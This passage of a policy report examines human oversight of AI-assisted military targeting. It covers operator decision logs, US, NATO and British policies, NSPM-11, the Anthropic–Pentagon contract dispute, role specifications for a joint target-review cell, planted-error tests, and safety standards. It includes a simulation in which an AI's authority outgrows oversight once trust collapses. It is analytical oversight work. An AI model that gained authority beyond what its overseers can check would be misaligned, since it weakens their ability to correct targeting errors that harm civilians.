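| 10:03:30 | (no entry) | Request refused; no drone free for 40 minutes |
| 10:04:05 | Operator approves nomination | Operator approves nomination; options were approve, reject or hold; 31 others waiting |

The bare log shows only that the operator approved a water truck. The full log shows that the operator had doubts and tried to resolve them. It also gives an investigator reason to ask the integrator why the image's age was hard to find, and the commander why no drone was free. It doesn't clear the operator completely, because "hold" was available. To judge the operator's responsibility, the investigator needs to know whether operators could use that option in practice or whether supervisors reprimanded them for it.

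The record should identify the version of the model that produced the score and what the force knew that day about its accuracy. If testers already knew that labels marked 86% were right far less often in that area, someone failed to tell the operator. The AutoPractices Project recommends planning for traceable decisions before development begins. It also recommends documenting who selected and labelled the training data, and designing displays that show which data points led the system to a target.

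A replay of the screen is better evidence than a list of events, but an investigator who already knows that the truck carried water will easily see a water tank in the image. Showing the same screen to other trained operators, without telling them the outcome, would help establish whether the mistake was reasonable.

### Whether logs protect operators

The full log helps this operator. In another case, it would be proper to use a log to show that an operator never opened the image even though nothing else was waiting. A record is unfair to operators when it captures their actions but omits the conditions they worked under.

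The 1988 *Vincennes* shootdown gives some real-world evidence, though one case can't establish a pattern. The ship's recorded data showed that the crew members who remembered the airliner descending were wrong. It also helped investigators explain the false F-14 label, which made the error understandable. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, but a prosecutor could have used the same recording against the crew.

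Modern software may further skew the evidence towards the operator. It can time every click to the second, while a commander's spoken instruction to hurry may leave no trace, and nobody may have written down why the ministry skipped a test. An inquiry that follows the best evidence will then look no further than the operator. To prevent this, a force has to record decisions made above the operator with similar care, including changes to the minimum score, staffing levels, dismissed warnings and delegations of authority.

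Who can obtain the log matters as much as what it contains. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which an explanation exists but nobody has the power to review it or provide a remedy. After Minab, Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews. A log is no help to an accused operator who cannot obtain it. Giving a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command, and giving the operator's lawyer a right of access to it, would reduce this problem without publishing secrets.

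Logging also changes how operators behave. Those who expect blame may open every image for a few seconds so that the log makes them look diligent. They may also accept a recommendation they doubt, because a documented refusal looks worse if the truck they spared later fires a missile. The US Air Force faces a similar problem after crashes and runs two inquiries. Witnesses can speak confidentially to a safety board to help prevent further accidents, while a separate board prepares an account for the public and for use in any disciplinary proceedings. Armed forces could investigate targeting mistakes the same way, provided that they do not use the confidential inquiry as a reason to withhold the public one.

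## What current rules say about the operator

The main policies on military AI cover the operator's judgment, training and power to stop a system, but mostly in general terms. None of them clearly requires a log as full as the one that recorded the operator's doubts about the water truck. The most detailed policy, the US directive on autonomy in weapons, may not apply to the software that labelled the truck a launcher, because that software is not itself a weapon.

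### Four policies compared

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds the whole US Department of Defense and replaced a 2012 version. In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed its ten measures, which are not legally binding. NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use date from 2021 and fit on a page. Britain's Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is an internal directive for the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces.

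| | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration | NATO principles | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | All Pentagon organisations | Endorsing states, voluntarily | NATO and its members, as a shared commitment | British defence staff; suppliers through contracts |
| Systems | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | All military AI | All AI applications in defence | All AI in defence |
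| Judgment | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Relevant staff exercise appropriate care | Appropriate levels of judgment and care | Clearly defined means of human control |
| Training | Each service certifies its operators' training | Staff understand the system's limits and the risk of automation bias | No specific duty | Staff need suitable skills and training |
| Information | System status, and which actions fall to the operator | Methods and data that defence staff can audit | Appropriately understandable applications | Outputs that the relevant people understand |
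| Power to stop | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Safeguards such as deactivation | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Depends on the means of control defined for each system |
| Records | Test data, data from use, reasons for skipping senior review | Documentation of development | Traceability through review procedures | Documented assessment of ethical risks |
| If someone breaks it | Officials can refuse approval; no stated penalty | No consequence | No consequence | Internal review; no stated penalty |

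Much in these texts depends on what "appropriate" means. The US government defended the word in a 2018 white paper as deliberately flexible, since the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. That is reasonable, because the operator of a Phalanx facing a dozen missiles can't do what an analyst with an hour can. But if the level varies, someone has to write down what it is for each system, or nobody can tell whether an operator has reached it. JSP 936 comes closest to requiring this, because it states that the means of human control must be clearly defined. It also requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

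The Declaration says training should reduce automation bias, which the US directive never mentions.

### What the US directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator selects. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sends the same weapon to find any tank of a particular model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. These count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make it likely the missile will find only the chosen target, so the classification depends partly on how carefully the crew works.

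An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before forces receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they aim at equipment and an operator supervises them. The Phalanx clearly fits this exemption, and Patriot's automatic mode probably does too. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design, testing and training.

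The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to "allow commanders and operators to exercise" appropriate judgment, which isn't quite the same as requiring anyone to exercise it. A separate clause requires people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law. Before a weapon enters service, the senior reviewers must verify that its displays, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. The directive doesn't set a pass mark, such as a minimum time to decide or a maximum rate of wrong approvals. It does order officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the Pentagon's AI ethics principles into practice, one of which is that staff exercise appropriate judgment and care. So the Pentagon seems to have wanted a measurable standard, but it left that standard to later guidance.

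The rules on displays are better. A display must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for instance by clearly indicating which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. A display that fully met this rule would have helped the *Gettysburg*'s crew, who believed that a faulty identification system was working. It would have been less help to the analyst looking at the truck, because the rule covers the system's condition but not the age or source of the evidence about a target.

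Not all autonomous weapons must let an operator stop them. "Operator-supervised" weapons must let a person end an engagement before damage reaches unacceptable levels. Other autonomous weapons don't need this override, but they must stop or seek further input if they can't finish an engagement within the time and area their users intended. Under the ethics principles, the Pentagon should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is difficult with a missile that has no radio link.

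The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The coordinates used in the Minab strike belonged to a school, but the missiles apparently hit the building that officers had chosen, so on a narrow reading the strike was not an unintended engagement. Tests that check only for unintended engagements in this sense would miss errors in the target record.

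### Judgment, control and command

The United States has favoured the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" for more than a decade. This standard lets a person make the important decision well before the weapon fires. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

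"Meaningful human control" is more demanding. Human Rights Watch and many pro-treaty states prefer it because it ties a person to the particular use of force. Horowitz's objection that "control" implies too much supervision explains much of the American resistance.

"Meaningful human command" shifts the focus from the operator to the commander. Its supporters, mostly from military ethics and defence studies, argue that armed forces have always used force through orders, limits and delegated authority. A general, for example, answers for a battalion without controlling every rifle. The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt has proposed that commanders sign an "advance control directive", modelled on patients' advance instructions for their medical care. It would set out what a system may do when nobody can supervise it in real time.

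Under the judgment standard, the weapon that searches a valley for launchers for six hours is acceptable if a well-informed commander decided that it suited the valley and the task. Supporters of meaningful control would also ask whether anyone could see what the weapon had found and stop it in time. They might accept 20 minutes over an empty road but not six hours over one that civilians use. Under the command standard, the commander must have set the area, targets and duration, and must answer for the result, but need not be able to stop each attack.

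The standards also lead to different conclusions about an analyst who approves a model's nomination in 20 seconds. The design arguably allows judgment, because the screen has a "reject" button. But the analyst has very little meaningful control, having had no time to check anything. The command standard shifts attention to whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough. For decision support, control is probably the most useful standard for examining an approval, and command for examining the analyst's working conditions. Neither phrase settles much until someone defines "meaningful", which is as vague as "appropriate".

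### The gap around decision support

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but it is not obvious whether this excludes Maven. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and ranking the selected ones, which are much of what Maven does. But the definition applies to a weapon system with those functions, and Maven supports many weapons without being part of any of them.

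CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. This case has grown stronger as approval and firing move closer together. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a smaller change: updating the existing definitions.

Reclassifying Maven would bring firmer, worthwhile requirements for testing, displays and operator training. However, as long as a person selects each target, Maven would count as semi-autonomous and still be exempt from the senior review. The three senior officials would still review a drone that picks its own targets on one battlefield, but not software that proposes thousands of targets across a whole region.

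The broader policies do cover decision support, but they impose weaker duties. Suppose four reviewers receive 300 nominations in a shift and have time to check 134 properly. None of the four policies sets a minimum time per check or a maximum number of nominations, so it would be hard to show that their commander had broken a specific rule. An inspector could argue that the reviewers had not exercised "appropriate" care, but the commander could reply that seven minutes per nomination was appropriate in wartime. The inspector would have somewhat stronger grounds under JSP 936, which requires the British ministry to assess the system's risks and define how people control it.

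This gap partly reflects the history of the debate. Governments and campaigners first worried about weapons that would attack without a human decision, so requiring a human to decide was a natural remedy. With decision-support systems, a human always formally decides, so the requirement is met even if nobody has checked whether it works.

### New rules in Washington

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable for their obligations. This emphasis is close to the concept of meaningful human command.

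Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

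Congress may go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", rather than only allow them to exercise it. Systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, and record the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

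The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so the requirement for target-selection records could matter a great deal for decision support, depending on which systems the final definitions include. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it assigns performance checks to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds. That cut would make it hard for the office to test more systems more rigorously.

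The House passed its own version of the bill in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The wording above comes from the June draft, and the negotiators may have changed that wording.

### Geneva and the REAIM summits

International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

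The experts will have an earlier draft to work from. A UN group of governmental experts had been negotiating a "rolling text", which its chair revised after each round. The 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American standard with its main rival. It also included limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration, and training for the people who use it. Combining the two standards may help governments agree on the wording while still disagreeing about what it requires.

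The draft covered weapons that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. It did not cover systems that recommend targets to a person, so even a binding treaty with this scope would not apply to most of Maven's work. Widening the scope now would probably make agreement within two years much harder, because more armed forces already depend on decision support.

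The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023, have a wider scope but less force. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed 20 non-binding principles. These affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and operator training. They also encourage countries to share information about their national oversight where national security allows. The United States and China did not sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. The loss of American support matters more than the lower total because US forces provide the best-documented case of AI-assisted targeting.

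### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments argued over these texts, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set limits by contract. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that the company's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

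In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused on the 26th. In early March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's model, Claude, a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

Each side had a serious argument about who should decide. The Pentagon could argue that elected leaders and the law should determine how the country fights, and that a force can't rely on a model whose maker may object during a war. The appeals court accepted a version of this. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised functions. Anthropic held that some uses should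 stay off limits even if they are lawful. This matters in practice because US policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "any lawful use" could include them.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the government had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

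Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's forecast has a thin basis, since it rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

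NSPM-11 has meanwhile made it harder for any supplier to insist on such terms. Companies may not withdraw a deployed model from military use on their own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, as Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) explains.

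Even if Anthropic had prevailed on every point, its ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have covered decision support and would have been hard to enforce. The same missile can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how its crew uses it, and a supplier would seldom see how a classified system was working in combat. Contract terms may be more useful for things a supplier controls, such as disclosing a model's known failures.

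### What an outsider could check

People outside the chain of command can check compliance with a rule only if the rule sets a clear test and they can see the result. Many provisions lack a clear test, and several of the better ones don't let outsiders see the result.

| Provision | Is there a clear test? | Who outside the force could see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval of an autonomous weapon (Directive 3000.09) | Yes: the officials approved it or did not | Usually nobody, unless the Pentagon discloses it |
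| Notice of a waiver of that approval (US law) | Yes: within 30 days | Congress, perhaps in a classified annex |
| Certified operator training (Directive 3000.09) | Partly: a certificate exists, but its standard may be weak | An inspector with access |
| Readily understandable displays (Directive 3000.09) | Not yet, but a trial with operators could supply one | An inspector with access |
| Ability to deactivate a system (several texts) | Yes for the function; rarely for whether it works in time | An inspector with access |
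| Records of target selection (Senate draft) | Yes: the records exist or do not | Investigators, depending on the final law |
| A responsible senior officer (JSP 936) | Yes: the organisation appointed one or did not | Parliament or the public, by asking |
| Appropriate judgment or care (most texts) | No | Nobody |

The Pentagon's senior review shows why access matters, because outsiders can't tell whether officials follow the rule even though it is clear. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to Human Rights Watch. That could mean the Pentagon was not developing such weapons, or that the exemptions covered everything it was developing. When reporters asked about the review in 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

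The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch calls a significant loophole. Congress now requires the Pentagon to give the defence committees its reasons for each waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University. Other laws require the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to send Congress a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

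These duties give legislators facts they can compare from year to year, even if the public sees few of them. But the duties concern autonomous weapons, and none requires the Pentagon to report how many nominations its reviewers received from Maven, how long they spent on each or how many they refused. Those figures would be easier to collect than evidence of "appropriate" judgment, because the software could record them automatically.

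## How to specify the operator's role

A role specification is a written statement of what an operator decides, with what information, time, training and authority, and how someone will check that the operator has them. Unlike a rule that "a human decides", it includes how many nominations a team is supposed to review in a shift. Without that number, an inspector who learns that the team reviewed 300 can't judge the figure.

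### Replacing "sufficient" with a figure

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 paper by Boardman and McNeish of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, offers a starting point. It builds on NATO research that divided human control into six dimensions. An operator needs freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict how it will behave.

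The operator who approved the water truck could choose freely only with a "hold" button that supervisors let people use. The operator needed a fresh image to understand the situation, and had to know that the one on the screen was 52 minutes old to understand the system. Predicting the model's behaviour required knowing how often it mistook water trucks for launchers.

A NATO research group drafted requirements for each dimension, with bracketed placeholders for the parts to be measured. For instance, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. Each project has to replace the placeholders with figures and devise a test, usually with real users in a live or simulated setting. Choosing the figures is difficult, and researchers still need to develop robust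 measures of human control, according to the summary of the NATO symposium that included Boardman and McNeish's paper.

These draft requirements mostly cover what the system must provide. A supplier can build a display that allows 15 minutes per nomination, but a commander can still send reviewers twice as many nominations as they can handle. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* dates the research group's final report to 14 January 2026. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* explains that the report treats human control as part of a complex system of people and technology, not a simple attribute. A role specification therefore has to bind the force as well as the supplier.

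### A cell with two nations and four reviewers

Imagine that Denmark and the Netherlands run a joint cell that reviews target nominations. Each country supplies a model and two of the four reviewers on each 12-hour shift. The cell's specification might look like this:

| Part | What the specification sets | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owned | Whether current evidence shows that this object is the type of target the nomination describes | Ask each reviewer separately what they decide, and compare the answers |
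| Authority | Any reviewer can refuse or hold a nomination; only the commander can reverse this, in writing | In a rehearsal, time how long a hold takes to stop a nomination |
| Information | The image and its date, a second source, the model's accuracy at that score, and the state of the links; no record past its review date without a named officer's signed override | Remove one item and see whether the software still allows approval |
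| Time and caseload | 15 minutes available for each nomination; at most 134 nominations a shift | Compare the software's logs with the limits |
| Qualification | Each nation's staff qualified on the other's model as well as their own | Plant 60 errors, of which the cell must catch 54 |
| Handover | The incoming reviewer repeats back faults, holds and open doubts | Introduce a fault just before a rehearsed shift change |
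| Failure | Nominations that depend on a failed link or model go on hold | Cut the link in a rehearsal |
| Record | What the reviewer saw and did, and the orders and limits the reviewer worked under | Ask an outsider to reconstruct one decision |
| Review | A retrained model, new area, staffing change, failed test or reported loss of control reopens the specification | Compare the dates of changes with the dates of reviews |

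The decision has to be narrow enough that two people can't each assume the other has made it. These reviewers judge what an object is, while the commander and the lawyer still decide whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. If the reviewers had to estimate that harm too, 15 minutes would probably be too short.

A refusal should take effect at once. If a reviewer needs a superior's consent to refuse, the superior is making the decision, and the specification should name that person instead. The two governments might also want a reviewer from each country to approve every nomination. That would take 30 minutes of reviewers' time per nomination and halve the limit to 67. Requiring a second reviewer only when the two models disagree or the target is near civilians would take less time.

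The override rule addresses the bypassed warnings at Minab. In the joint cell, the software would hold an expired record until an officer signed for it. Each signature should cover one record and give a reason, so that an officer could not approve 500 records with one click. The review date should be counted from the last time someone examined an image and confirmed what the building was. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab entry several times without updating it, so resetting the date whenever someone opened the record would have made the entry falsely appear current.

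A reviewer must be able to take the full 15 minutes, but one who sees at once that a "launcher" is a haystack can reject it and move on. When the 135th nomination arrives, the software should hold it and alert the commander. Raising the limit should also require a signature.

A qualification should name the model and version it covers. A Dutch reviewer who knows last year's version of the Danish model may not know that the new version confuses different vehicles than the old one did.

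Handover between nations needs as much care as handover between shifts. A Danish reviewer who hands over a half-finished check should also pass on any suspicion, for example that two reports came from the same image. The Dutch reviewer who takes over then needs a fresh 15 minutes, because reading a colleague's notes does not replace checking the target.

### When a link or model fails

When a link drops, the joint cell can put a nomination on hold, but a drone already in flight still has to take some action. Boardman and McNeish point out that jamming, fast threats or too many vehicles can make live supervision impossible, and that people may then have to exercise control in advance. People can do this by limiting the area, duration and permitted actions, and by setting conditions for aborting.

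These choices can change the operator's role completely. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* describes armed drones that use AI to track a target and adjust their final path when jamming cuts the signal. This gives a remotely controlled drone some or even full autonomy. The specification should state whether the drone may only keep following the target its operator chose or may also look for another, and the operator should know this before launch.

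A failing model calls for a similar preset response. Some researchers would instead let the AI's authority rise and fall with circumstances. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a planning cell in which the AI's authority *U* changes at this rate:

$$\dot{U} = 0.45\,T + 0.35\,S - 0.25\,\sigma$$

*T* is the operator's trust in the AI, *S* is how closely the two share the same picture of the situation, and *σ* is uncertainty in the environment. The simulation starts with *T* at 0.40, *S* at 0.25 and *σ* at 0.35. The last two terms are then both 0.0875 and cancel, so at first the AI's authority grows only because the operator trusts it.

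The arrangement works for about 30 simulated minutes, but then trust collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce the AI's authority. The researchers chose the coefficients, so the result isn't evidence about real teams, but it illustrates the danger of withdrawing authority gradually. In the joint cell, a model that starts producing strange outputs should immediately lose its authority to nominate, and the reviewers should switch to a lower caseload they have already practised.

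### What a planted-error test can prove

To test the cell, inspectors could plant six wrong nominations in each of ten shifts and require the reviewers to catch 54 of the 60. Spreading them out makes the test more realistic than a single session in which everyone expects errors. During live operations, the software must stop planted nominations from leaving the cell, and someone must test that block beforehand, because a planted target that reached a crew could get people killed.

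Catching 54 of 60 is a 90% success rate, but the cell's true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The observed rate *p̂* is 0.9, the number of errors *n* is 60, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is (0.932 ± 0.082) / 1.064, or about 80% to 95%.

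The same pass is compatible with a cell that catches 95% of wrong nominations and with one that catches 80%. In the earlier example, 73% of the model's nominations were wrong, which would be about 98 of the 134 in a shift. The first cell would approve about five wrong targets per shift, and the second about 20.

The pass mark also separates good cells from mediocre ones rather poorly:

| True share of errors caught | Chance of catching at least 54 of 60 |
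|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 85% | 18% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 97% |

A cell that really catches 85% of errors will usually fail a single test, but if it can take the test five times, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. A cell that catches exactly 90% fails about two tests in five. Inspectors should therefore count every attempt and pool the results. If a cell catches 540 of 600 errors over ten tests, the range for its true catch rate narrows to between 87% and 92%, provided that its staff and models haven't changed much between tests.

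The kinds of error in the test matter as much as their number. Suppose the 60 errors consist of 15 outdated records, 15 civilian sites, 15 pairs of reports from a single image and 15 labels that the two countries define differently. A cell that missed only six outdated records would just pass, with 54, despite letting through 40% of the kind of error apparently behind the Minab strike. The test therefore needs a minimum score for each kind of error, and preferably for each reviewer.

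Inspectors also have to count the correct nominations that reviewers reject. Otherwise a cell could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

### When an operator counts as a safeguard

Engineers also need to know the operator's role, because the safety work they must do can depend on it. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US military's system safety standard, says that engineers can't estimate the risk from software from its past failures alone. Instead, they assign each software function a control category, based on how much the function controls and whether anything independent can intervene. They combine this category with the severity of the worst likely harm to find the required level of engineering rigour.

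The table shows the result when a failure could kill someone. The examples apply the categories to systems in this report.

| Control category | The software's role | Possible example | Required safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance to detect a fault and intervene | A gun whose operator has half a second to veto a shot | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
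| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | A supervised weapon that its operator has time to stop | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs a person or another control to complete a command, or informs critical decisions, with independent checks on each hazard | A nomination that a reviewer checks against a second source | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth |
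| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | A planning aid that suggests where to look | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazards and supplies no safety-related information | Software that formats a staff roster | None specific to safety |

If the worst outcome is a serious injury, time to intervene reduces the required work, because a category 2 function does not need the code analysis. If the worst outcome is death, the work is reduced only in category 3, which has independent checks as well as time to intervene. The case for putting a targeting model in category 3 would be weak if its reviewer had 15 minutes but saw only the model's own image.

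A change in workload can therefore undermine an engineering decision. Suppose developers put the Danish model in category 3 because reviewers compare every nomination with a second source. If the commander then raises the limit from 134 to 300 and the reviewers stop making that comparison, the developers' reason for not analysing the code no longer holds, even though the code is the same. The wording of category 2 is also confusing, because it assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time an operator needs, when the drafters presumably meant the reverse.

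The standard advises engineers to reassess all control categories when existing software becomes part of a larger system. This advice suits the joint cell. The Danish model might have been safe enough in Denmark, where reviewers could check it against Danish radio intercepts, but a Dutch reviewer without access to those intercepts is a weaker safeguard.

*MIL-STD-882E* also ranks ways of reducing a hazard, from most to least preferred: removing it by design, other design changes, engineered safety features, warning devices, and procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. An order that "a human must decide" is a procedure, so it ranks lowest. The alerts before the Minab strike were warnings, one step higher. Software that blocks an expired record until someone signs for it is an engineered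 safety feature, which ranks above both.

This edition seems to be current, with one amendment. Change 1, of September 2023, carried out early steps in the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm, according to a presentation by two Pentagon safety officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). A U.S. Air Force safety supplement dated 1 May 2026 still uses that version. The standard fits machine learning imperfectly, because reading the code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned. Much of the missing evidence has to come from tests such as the one with 60 planted errors.

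### The "Losing the Loop" model

Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, have proposed a broader framework. *Losing the Loop* (2026), the first of their two essays, argues that forces in a hurry are tempted to stop validating a system they have come to rely on. The system's own data may then hide its errors. If a model labels a water truck a launcher and the damage report after the strike uses the same label, the force records a destroyed launcher and the model appears to have been right.

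Annett and Giordano's second essay sets out five levels of autonomy and the human involvement each requires. At the lowest level, assistive AI, operators validate the outputs. At the middle level, where the system carries out limited tasks, the military must enforce review cycles and define the points at which people intervene. At the highest level, people exercise control mainly through testing before deployment and limits in doctrine. They also propose a command model called SYNTHComm, with mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, transparent outputs and auditable decision logs.

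The framework usefully shows how the human role moves from judging outputs to setting limits, but it gives no way to tell whether the role is working. The joint cell probably belongs at the second level, which requires "critical interrogation of assumptions and model logic". A reviewer could claim to have done that in 20 seconds, and the essays provide no minimum time, error rate or test that could disprove the claim.

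Giving a whole system one grade also hides differences between its functions. The same software might only recommend targets but assign aircraft to them automatically. Annett and Giordano themselves warned in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that autonomy in one function doesn't make the whole system autonomous. *MIL-STD-882E* handles this better by classifying each function separately. The 2026 essays also overstate Directive 3000.09 by saying it mandates human involvement in every operational engagement. The directive actually requires that designs allow appropriate human judgment.

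In May the two researchers took a different line on checkpoints. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, their opinion piece, argues that a final approval comes too late because software has already narrowed the choices, while approving every step is too slow. They would instead build the commander's intent into the software. They represent the AI's behaviour as a spectrum, with lasting objectives at low frequencies and quick reactions at high ones. A weighting function then strengthens or suppresses each part:

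$$S(f) = W(f) \times A(f)$$

*A* is what the AI would do by itself, *W* is the weighting that people set, and *S* is what the system actually does. The example of the truck ranked fortieth on the list suggests that the piece is right about the late approval. But the piece doesn't explain how to measure the "frequency" of a targeting decision or choose a weight for it, so the equation is closer to a metaphor than a design. Built-in intent also depends on correct data. An instruction never to strike schools would not have protected the school in Minab, because the target record listed it as a naval facility.

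### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes involving operators much earlier. Wood, a philosopher, compares an opaque AI system to a military dog. A handler can't explain the dog's reasoning but has trained with it, knows what unsettles it and decides when to let it off the leash. AI "handlers" would take part in a model's training, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they could halt a strike. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. Because they would know the system well, they would also be responsible for what it did.

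Wood's best suggestion is that operators should try to make the model fail. A reviewer who has repeatedly caused errors with water trucks will probably remember to check for water tanks. These attempts would also supply realistic errors for the planted-error test.

The analogy works less well once a model is in service. A dog has one or two handlers and changes slowly, whereas thousands of people may use the same model and a supplier can replace it overnight. Wood recognises that a mistake can spread through networked systems, unlike one dog's mistake, and calls the proposal only a sketch. The proposal also relies heavily on handlers' "gut feelings". The Australian trainee officers stayed confident even when they were wrong, so a force should test handlers' feelings before trusting them. It could ask handlers to predict which images a model will mislabel, then compare their predictions with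 those of people who have only read the model's accuracy record.

There is little evidence yet that learning alongside a machine improves results. Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment with human-robot search-and-rescue teams in which structured joint learning helped people understand their robot partners but didn't necessarily improve team performance.

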